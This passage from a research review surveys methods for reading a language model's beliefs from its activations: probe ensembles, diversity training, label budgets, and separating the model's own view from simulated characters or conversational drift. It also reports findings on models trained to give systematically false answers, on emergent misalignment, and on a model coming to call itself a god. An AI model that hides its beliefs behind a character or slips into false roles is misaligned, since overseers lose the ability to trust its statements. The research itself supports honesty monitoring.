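A majority vote of the random probes in the example is right only 50% of the time, because four-fifths of them follow the distractor and make their mistakes on the same questions. A probe that follows truth is always right, and one that follows the distractor is right half the time, so the average accuracy is about 60%. If 128 probes with this accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 99% of the time.

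*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general rule for such cases. Let S be whatever the voters share, and let p(S) be the probability that a voter is right given S. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that p(S) is below ½. In the example, S is whether the distractor matches the correct answer. Half the time it does, and every probe is right. The other half of the time, only 20% of the probes are right, so the majority is wrong.

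The rule also shows that correlated errors are not always fatal. If p(S) stays above ½ whatever S is, the majority still converges on the truth, only more slowly. *Odds Law* measures the slowdown by the number of independent voters that would give equally stable vote shares,

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In the example, the correlation between two probes' errors is about 0.66, so the 128 probes are worth only one and a half independent voters.

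Voting works best when the probes' errors are independent and only a minority of probes are wrong on any given question. Probes that read the same activations can violate both conditions, because most of them can pick up the same salient feature instead of truth.

Votes among whole language models have a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as the group "knowing" the answer, but this is of little use without a way to pick out the right answer. If each question had four options and all 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

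Choosing voters from different sources may not make them independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' output and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other as judges from the same company. It recommends using a small trusted dataset to decide between majority voting and methods that discount correlated judges.

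### Two ways to weight an ensemble

In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested ensembles on the datasets with distractors described earlier. They assumed a researcher has a pretrained model, a hard unlabelled dataset and a much easier labelled one. Their easy dataset contained comparisons between numbers.

Each ensemble had 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components of the differences within contrast pairs. The ensemble's truth score was a weighted sum of the probes' scores. The researchers tried two kinds of weights:

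- Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training questions and −1 otherwise. This prevents probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out.
- Easy-label weighting measures each probe's AUROC on the easy dataset and makes its weight proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1).

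Easy-label weighting is a compromise between voting and choosing a single probe. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But if one probe has an AUROC of 0.9 and the other 127 have 0.5, the good probe gets only 30% of the total weight.

The researchers also tested a single probe trained to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the CCS loss would find features that matter in the hard dataset while the easy labels excluded distractors.

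### Results with distractors

From experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles sometimes help but do not reliably prevent the failures described earlier for CCS and contrast PCA. On the maths problems, a professor's answer still harmed most methods far more than changes to punctuation or tense. On LIAR, only PCA ensembles followed factual correctness more than political leaning. They failed on Civil Comments, and a researcher without labels could not have known which result to expect. The combined loss failed on both datasets.

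The random ensembles' failure on LIAR fits the voting example, since most random probes would follow political leaning if it is more salient than correctness. Principal components partly avoid this problem. If leaning and correctness lie along separate components, only one probe follows each, so leaning no longer has a majority. But the leaning probe's scores are still larger, so this does not fully explain why the PCA ensembles succeeded. On Civil Comments, sexually explicit comments may often be toxic too, which would make the two features harder to separate.

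One remedy is to rescale the probes so that their scores all have the same variance. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems with a professor's answer, and it made the ensembles worse. In the voting example, rescaling would shrink the scores of the probes that follow the distractor, but those probes would still be in the majority.

The results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work without labels, because the researchers needed correct labels to make two choices. They picked the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems, and they decided which end of each fully unsupervised probe meant "true".

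### Why easy labels might help, and how they can fail

The example with two features suggests that easy labels should work better in an ensemble than they did. If the distractor is absent from the easy questions, as comparisons between numbers don't mention a professor, every probe with a positive θ₂ ranks all the easy questions correctly. But four in five of these probes follow the distractor on the hard questions, so picking the probe with the best score on the easy questions would be no better than picking one of these probes at random.

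Adding the probes together works much better. Every probe with a positive θ₂ moves the sum towards truth, but θ₁ is negative as often as positive, so the distractor's contributions mostly cancel. The sum of 64 such probes follows truth about 98% of the time.

Real random ensembles did not achieve this on LIAR. One likely reason is that a random direction picks up many features besides these two, so its easy score is a noisy measure of how much truth it contains. Another is that the direction separating true number comparisons from false ones may differ from the one for political statements.

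The combined loss can also favour the wrong probe. For example, the probe (0, 3) uses only truth, and the probe (3, 3) uses both features. On the easy questions, where the distractor is absent, both place the texts at 3 or −3, so they have the same supervised loss and the labels cannot distinguish them. On the hard questions, (0, 3) answers correctly and has a symmetrised CCS loss of about 0.002. The probe (3, 3) follows the distractor and is wrong half the time, but its CCS loss is only about 0.000003 because it places the texts further from zero, at ±6 or ±12. The combined loss is therefore lower for (3, 3), though a penalty on large weights could reverse this.

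### Questions with no factual answer

A good truth score should be close to the middle for questions that have no correct answer, or none that the model could know. To test this on the larger model Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms.

They measured relative confidence, which is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions:

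½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G is the set of scores on maths, P is the set of scores on political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Some invented scores show how it behaves.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| 1 or −1 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 80% |
| 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 50% |
| 4 or 2 | −4 or −2 | 5% |

In the last row, the probe mostly detects which dataset a claim comes from.

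Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths dataset. If the average scores on the two datasets are equal, a relative confidence below 60% means that the political scores are at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the maths from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths but was overconfident about politics, and Canavan and colleagues report in their blog post that it came to classify all the liberal answers as correct. A PCA ensemble with easy-label weights ranked the maths solutions poorly.

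An ensemble could in principle identify such questions, because when its probes disagree, their scores partly cancel and the total ends up near the middle. The results suggest that the probes did not disagree enough, or that a few high-variance probes dominated the sum. However, Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of datasets was unrealistic, and the large difference between maths and politics made it easy for a probe to learn the wrong distinction.

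A supervised probe did well when trained to output 0.5 for political claims. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* instead uses three categories, "true", "false" and "neither". Both approaches need examples already labelled as having no factual answer.

### Training candidates to disagree

Choosing from a list of candidates works only if the truth direction is among them. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed DivDis, a method for finding more varied candidates, and tested it mainly on image classifiers.

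Suppose all the labelled photos show cows on grass or camels on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds would both label these photos perfectly, but they would disagree about a cow in the desert. DivDis trains a network with several outputs, or heads. Each head has to label the training photos correctly, while the heads' predictions have to be statistically independent on unlabelled photos that include other combinations of animal and background. Someone then labels a few photos on which the heads disagree and keeps the most accurate head.

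The training loss penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head and its reversal disagree on every photo but use the same feature. Recursive CCS has a related weakness, because it only requires probes to be perpendicular, and perpendicular probes can give identical answers.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with ordinary ensembles on images of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. The test included all four combinations of bird and background, and the figures are percentage accuracies on the worst combination.

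| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained models | 34.8 |
| The same, choosing the better one with labels | 36.0 |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4 |

Labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, probably because both models had learned to rely on the background despite their different random starts, so there were no distinct candidates to choose between.

DivDis can also miss a feature. In another test, each image combined four small pictures (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle), and all four predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head's accuracy was 99.4% for digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for vehicles. A model trained to recognise the vehicles reached 68.7%, so the images contained usable information about them, but no head relied on it much. If truth is the least salient of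 several features, DivDis could miss it too.

### Limits of diversity

How well training for disagreement works also depends on how the features relate in the unlabelled data. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree elsewhere. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. D-BAT worked best when the distractor gave the wrong answer on every unlabelled example, and DivDis worked best when the distractor was right half the time. Away from these points, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the distractor always gave the right answer, both methods fell to chance, because nothing in the unlabelled data distinguished the features.

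A loss that rewards independence between probes is a serious problem for truth probing, because what most people believe is usually true. If one probe follows common belief, a probe that follows truth will agree with it on most questions, so the loss would push the second probe away from truth.

Adding more candidates does not guarantee success either. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n examples, 2n − 1 labellings can be as diverse as the method requires without any of them beating chance. The idea is easy to see with four questions, where a tick means that the labelling is correct:

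| Labelling | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| C | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| D | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| E | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| F | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Any two of these labellings agree on at most two questions, but all six are only 50% accurate.

In practice, the candidates also depend on what the pretrained network represents well. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by as much as 20 points, and increasing the number of candidates from two to five did not close the gap. A truth probe similarly depends on the language model's representations. A direction with high variance usually corresponds to something the model has learned, which is an advantage over arbitrary labellings, but the model may have learned many things besides truth.

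### How many labels it takes to choose

If one of the k candidates on the list is always right, finding it takes log₂ k labels, rounded up, provided each label eliminates half of the remaining candidates. This requires questions on which those candidates split evenly. Under these conditions, 20 candidates require five labels and 128 require seven.

With imperfect candidates and randomly chosen questions, the number can be far higher. Lee and colleagues prove that

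m = 2 ln(2k/δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to find the best candidate with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best candidate and the runner-up. For a 95% chance of success, this gives the following numbers.

| Candidates | Best is ahead by 40 points | By 10 points | By 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 877 | about 88,000 |
| 20 | 84 | 1,337 | about 134,000 |
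| 128 | 107 | 1,709 | about 171,000 |

Going from 2 candidates to 128 only doubles the number, while shrinking the gap to one-tenth of its size multiplies it by 100. Very small gaps matter less than they appear to in the table, since choosing a runner-up that is one point behind lowers accuracy by only one point.

The formula covers the worst case, and labelling only the questions on which candidates disagree takes far fewer labels. Suppose two candidates disagree on 20% of questions and the better one is right on three-quarters of those, which puts it 10 points ahead overall. Nine labels on such questions identify it with 95% probability. Lee and colleagues found a similar reduction on images that each combined a digit with a vehicle. One label on an image where the heads disagreed was enough to choose the better head, while random labelling worked with about 32.

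Labels can also be used to combine candidates instead of choosing one. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used labelled data to find perpendicular directions that each predict the label, then fitted a weighted sum of them on a few labels from a new dataset. This can recover a feature that lies between the candidates, but the number of labels needed to keep the same precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of directions, not with its logarithm. On a dataset of animal photos with one label per class, the method reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a classifier fitted to all the dimensions. With five labels per class, the two were nearly equal.

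*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) treats many vectors inside a language model as separate truth predictors, ranks them on 30 labelled examples, and takes a majority vote among the best. With so many candidates, some can score well by luck. Among 10,000 predictors that guess at random between two options, about seven would get at least 24 of 30 questions right. Voting helps because lucky guessers are unlikely to make the same errors as each other on new questions, but it would not cancel the shared errors of predictors that all follow the same distractor.

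### When the labels are all easy

These calculations assume that the labelled questions resemble the ones that matter. Easy-to-hard transfer uses labels from easier questions, so the Δ in the formula is the gap between candidates on those questions. If two candidates agree on every easy question, Δ is zero, and no number of easy labels can separate them.

Suppose one candidate tracks truth and another tracks what most people believe. Most people know the answers to easy questions, so they can label them reliably, but the two candidates will also usually agree on them. If the candidates disagree on 1% of easy questions, a researcher needs labels for 299 randomly chosen ones to have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. The labellers may also share the popular belief on exactly those questions where the candidates disagree. Their labels would then favour the wrong candidate,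 and collecting more labels would make the researcher more likely to choose it.

A researcher who suspects a particular rival to truth can look for questions on which the two give different answers. Questions about well-documented misconceptions, for example, can separate truth from popular belief, because experts know the correct answers. This doesn't help with rivals that nobody has thought of. If the candidates' answers to the hard questions differ, the researcher at least knows that the choice between them matters, even when no available label can settle it.

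Evidence on easy-to-hard transfer is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on other types of task. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) examined training whole language models and found only limited transfer from easy examples to hard ones, although some earlier studies had found easy examples almost as useful as hard ones.

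Selecting a probe using easy questions requires a weaker assumption than training one on them. Candidates can be less accurate on hard questions, as long as the best candidate on the easy questions is also the best on the hard ones. A candidate that tracks common belief breaks this condition, and one that tracks what a well-informed person would say could break it too. The second candidate would match every label that experts can give, and differ from truth only where the experts are wrong.

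## Telling the model's own beliefs from simulated ones

A simulated belief is one the model attributes to a person, group or character. If a prompt asks for a letter by Charles Darwin, the letter should describe light as a wave in an invisible ether, even if the model represents that claim as false.

Consistency constraints rarely exclude simulated beliefs, because a sensible person's beliefs, like common beliefs, can be consistent without being true. In the experiments with Alice, the prompt named the person whose beliefs could be mistaken for the model's own, but it is often unclear from ordinary text whose beliefs the model is representing.

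### Whether a model has one set of beliefs

Looking for the model's own beliefs assumes that it has some, apart from those of the characters it can play. One possible definition is that a belief is the model's own if it stays the same whichever character the model is playing.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a related idea, that a model acts as if it had a single degree of belief about each case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers depend on one hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumption is

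P(yes) = sigmoid(α + β · ln[z/(1 − z)])

where α and β are fitted separately for each prompt. With highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

The prompts varied the decision but not the character, so z could belong either to the model or to the assistant it plays by default. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle which. They also let models reason about a case before answering, and found that the inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs held in one conversation from those of the underlying model.

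*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If so, a model may have no set of beliefs that stays the same across the characters it plays.

### The few-candidates argument

Burns anticipated the problem of simulated beliefs. Soon after the 2022 study appeared, he argued from four premises that a search could still find the model's own view because there would be few other candidates.

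The first premise is that a highly capable model will represent whether a statement is true, even when no human knows. If a prompt contains many hard questions, each followed by the correct answer, a good predictor of text should continue with correct answers when it can. Representing whether the text so far is true would help it do so, just as representing the sentiment of a review helps it predict the rest. Burns put the probability of this premise at 75–80%, allowing for a suitable prompt or a small change in training. He added that the premise could fail because a model might encode knowledge that it never connects to sentences, as a game-playing program encodes which positions are strong.

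The second premise is that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, such as what a typical human would say, which is useful for predicting most texts. Representing what Bill Gates would say is seldom useful unless the prompt mentions him.

The third is that a search can list these features, for example by finding one and then looking for others that are uncorrelated with it. This step is doubtful because the model's view and a typical human's view are strongly correlated, which is also the problem with training probes to disagree.

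If the candidates include the model's own view, picking it out takes little information. Burns expected to need one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

The fourth premise is that this information can come from something other than labels. Burns's main example uses questions that no human can answer. A direction for what a human would say should give values near the middle on these questions, while a direction for the model's own view should give values near either end if the model encodes the answer. The table applies this test to three candidates.

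| Candidate | Easy fact | Common misconception | Question beyond human knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own view | Confident, right | Confident, right | Confident, right |
| A typical human's view | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure |
| The view of an imagined superhuman adviser with a few false beliefs | Confident, right | Confident, right | Confident, sometimes wrong |

The last column separates the model from the typical human but not from the adviser, and a researcher can check it without knowing the answers. The test also needs a probe whose outputs reflect uncertainty, but CCS training pushes outputs towards 0 and 1.

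Burns considered a model simulating an adviser that lies, where a researcher has found both the model's view and the liar's but doesn't know which is which. The two disagree exactly where the liar says something false. Burns proposed that a simulation of a liar has to keep track of its lies, so the activations behind the liar's answers should predict the disagreements better than those behind the model's own view. This would not work for a sincerely mistaken adviser, because it has no lies to keep track of.

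### Reasons to expect many candidates

Robert Huben replied in December 2022 that language models are very good at role-play and might represent hundreds of perspectives instead of a few. These could include superhuman reasoners with different political outlooks who disagree in complicated ways, and the majority could be wrong. He accepted that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the others, but wanted to see this tested. He also pointed out that Burns and colleagues had measured agreement with correct answers, which is the same as agreement with the model's knowledge only if the model knows those answers.

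Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions helps a model learn to predict internet text. A model has room for many such features because it can use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than its activations have dimensions.

In a discussion post about the same research, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues extend this to more capable systems. Such a system could simulate other superhuman agents, including one almost identical to itself but wrong about the statement under test. It might have reason to do so, because imagining that one is wrong is a normal way to examine a belief. They also suspect that some features appear only under particular prompts, so a search with one prompt could miss the model's own view.

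The number of candidates may also depend on how a model stores facts. A reply to Burns describes a model that represents groups of facts along separate directions. Suppose there are three groups, about climate, vaccines and trade, with true statements at +1 and false ones at −1 along their group's direction. Adding the three directions gives a truth direction. Subtracting the climate direction instead of adding it gives the view of someone who is wrong about climate but right about vaccines and trade. There are 2³ = 8 such combinations. All are equally consistent, and if each group has the same number of statements, all are equally salient. With 100 groups, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations.

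Another commenter objected that a model has too few parameters to store exponentially many features. But the model doesn't need to store the combinations, since a linear probe can form any of them from the 100 directions. The better objection is that real models do not seem to keep their facts so separate. Bürger and colleagues, for example, found a direction that works across many topics.

There is direct evidence that models represent at least some simulated beliefs. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories whose main character may be mistaken. Linear probes could accurately read both what was true in the story and what the character believed.

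It is less clear whether unsupervised searches find simulated beliefs when no prompt states them. Farquhar and colleagues tried to make CCS find the beliefs of political groups, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but obtained only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including a bug and a model too weak to notice the pattern. Most of the researchers remained 90–95% confident that CCS can discover other entities' beliefs, and one was 75% confident, but the experiment doesn't support that conclusion.

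They also say what would change their minds about unsupervised methods. One example is evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, which they find moderately plausible. Another is an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a search has found. Burns's argument depends on that knowledge being among them, since otherwise choosing between the features can't identify it.

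### Models that err when the prompt names Bob

The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob, provide a controlled test, because the researchers decided what Bob gets wrong. They built 12 datasets, each with correct labels and a second set that follows a systematic error. Some of Bob's errors are:

- In addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.
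- In geography, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.
- For reviews, he calls any text that contains a word from a list of positive words favourable.

Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

The main experiment trained probes on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of a dataset) and tested whether they could identify the correct answers to Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method closed.

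| Method | Labels used to find the direction | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | Yes | 72% |
| Mean difference | Yes | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 68% |
| CCS | No | 54% |
| Contrast PCA | No | 54% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, where the researchers had trained the model to give his answers, right or wrong. When the questions did not also become harder, the probe closed 89% of the gap. The activations in Bob's contexts contained almost as much information about the correct answer as those in Alice's, so the training had changed the model's answers without removing its ability to work out the correct ones.

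In the middle layers, logistic regression probes trained on Alice's answers usually remained correct when the name changed to Bob. In later layers, they sometimes switched to Bob's answers along with the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of its best margin over chance on Alice's questions. For example, if the best AUROC is 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. Applying this rule requires labels only for questions that people can check.

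When trained on Alice's contexts, CCS and contrast PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers at any layer. Performance on Alice's questions also predicted performance on Bob's better for these unsupervised methods than for supervised probes, although the unsupervised methods often scored low on both. Both methods did much worse when the training data included Bob's contexts and questions of every difficulty, as described in the discussion of linear erasure. A researcher who doesn't know which contexts contain a simulated character has only this kind of mixed data to train on.

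The accuracy of the unsupervised probes also depended on how the prompts were worded. On Mistral-7B, contrast PCA closed 59% of the gap when every question used the same template, but only 6% when the templates varied. For CCS, the share fell from 67% to about zero. Ending each varied prompt with a question about whether the statement was factually correct raised the share to 64% for contrast PCA and 52% for CCS.

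Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without deciding which answers were true. They recorded the probe's output at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of outputs was for a new question. With the best probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. People could use such a detector to notice when a model is answering in an unfamiliar way, even if they don't know whose beliefs the model is expressing.

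### What Bob can and cannot show

These experiments show that a model's activations can still contain information about the truth when it gives a character's false answers, and that a probe fitted where the model is truthful can recover much of that information. This holds even for some questions about the character. In the hemisphere dataset, the question is whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere, yet the best probe closed 92% of the gap towards reporting where the city really is.

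The models learned to play Bob through brief training that usually changed only a small number of added weights, which might have left their knowledge unusually intact. When Mallen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the best probe still closed 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the lighter training on the same models. But a model learns to simulate people in general during its original training, and those simulations may be more closely connected to how it represents facts.

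The experiments cannot show that the model has a view of its own, because Alice is also a character. Her answers are always correct, so a probe for what Alice would say gets the same score as a probe for what the model itself takes to be true. Testing in Bob's contexts does not separate the two probes either if the model can work out Alice's answer there.

In another experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers in his contexts and tested them in Alice's. These probes did not follow the change in the model's output either. This suggests that Bob's answers and the correct ones were available in both contexts, and that the training labels determined which a probe found.

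Bob also differs from a typical human in applying his rule to hard questions as confidently as to easy ones, and the model has to know the correct sum to reproduce his addition errors. Burns's test relies on the simulated human being unsure about questions where the model is confident, so it would not distinguish Bob from Alice. Evaluating the test would require a character who doesn't know the answers to hard questions.

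### Characters from history

Historical figures are closer to the characters a model learns from ordinary text. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied ten of them, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past periods. For each, they collected false statements the character would have believed and similar ones the character would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a truth probe should score them alike, while a probe for the character's beliefs should separate them.

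The researchers trained supervised truth probes and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then used several methods to make Llama 3.3 70B adopt each character. A prompt describing the character made the model identify as that person every time, but hardly changed what it represented as true. The table shows the effects of three kinds of further training. For the last column, the model first asserted a false claim, and a user then replied that many experts disagree.

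| Training | Average shift towards "true" | Stood by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written account of a character's worldview and then on the character's descriptions of itself. Training on the harmful advice produced emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. The shift in the harmful-advice row is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so it covers different beliefs from the other two rows.

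After the model was trained on answers written in character, false statements that the character believed scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for truths that people of the period accepted. The model could therefore argue for the ether while representing it as closer to false than true. This supports Burns's hope that a model's own view can remain separate from a simulated one, at least when a prompt or light training sets the role. Deeper training makes the two harder to distinguish, because the character's beliefs may become the model's own.

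For all 15 characters, the prompt slightly raised the scores of false statements the character believed relative to the matched statements, so the truth probe was at least slightly sensitive to the role. Sturgeon and colleagues used labels to find the truth direction, so their results don't show which direction an unsupervised search would return while the model plays Darwin.

### How earlier statements change the reading

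A probe's reading can also change when no character is involved. Schouten and colleagues placed premises before the statements they tested. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere might come before the claim that its shortest day falls in June. They tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them trained to follow instructions.

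Some sensitivity to context is desirable, because a relevant premise should change how likely a claim is. On science questions with Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave claims an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

But premises made of random characters typically changed the same probe's output about as much as real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it 90% as much. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters relative to that of real premises. Much of the probe's dependence on context is therefore measurement error rather than a sign that the model has updated a belief.

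Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "incorrect" to test whether the model relies on the text or on its own assessment of the premise. The label should change the probability of the claim that follows only if the model relies on the text. In the later layers, the instruction-trained OLMo relied more on the text than the original version did. A probe on such a model may therefore measure what follows from the speaker's assertions, even where the model would classify those assertions as false.

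In these experiments, no layer had a probe that was accurate but ignored the premises. If these models have beliefs that don't depend on context, probing different layers did not reveal them.

### Drift over a conversation

Longer contexts can reverse a probe's readings. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports experiments mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers fitted a supervised probe to basic science questions with no preceding conversation. When a user announced "opposite day" and the model began giving wrong answers, the probe's readings reversed. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that fits the context, which is normally the true one.

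The researchers then included opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that stayed correct in both situations. They tested it on two longer conversations, one in which a model discusses whether it is conscious, and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers to general questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

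The model's own answers changed too. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | No conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science | 99 | 95 |
| Consciousness | 86 | 36 |
| Chakras | 78 | 0 |

Which answers about consciousness are correct is open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

CCS was less reliable than the supervised probe. The researchers kept only the CCS runs that did well on general questions without a conversation. These runs usually beat chance on questions about consciousness and chakras before the relevant conversation, but usually fell below chance on the same questions after it. Many also fell below chance on general questions, on which the supervised probe still did well.Itting the sign of a CCS probe with a few labelled questions at the start would therefore not reliably keep it correct for the whole conversation.

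Several results suggest the probes followed the role the model was playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched as the speaker changed. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly reversed the shift. Science fiction stories caused much less change, possibly because they were clearly fiction. The readings hardly shifted in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma but did in the 12- and 27-billion versions, so the problem may be worse in more capable models.

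These findings seem to conflict with those on historical characters, where a prompt barely moved the truth readings. One reason may be that Sturgeon and colleagues tested statements in the user's turn, whereas the Gemma experiments tested answers in the model's turn. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results for statements in the model's turn. Another possible reason is that a prompt to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, while a model can slip into a role during a long conversation without being told to. Having a model adopt Darwin's beliefs gradually, over many turns, would test this second explanation.

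A researcher could look for the model's own beliefs by fitting a truth direction in many contexts and keeping only what stays constant. Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data was a small version of this, but the resulting direction still reversed in conversations unlike the training examples. A wider range of contexts might work better, but the researcher would need to know which answers should stay the same and which the model has good reason to change when the context changes.
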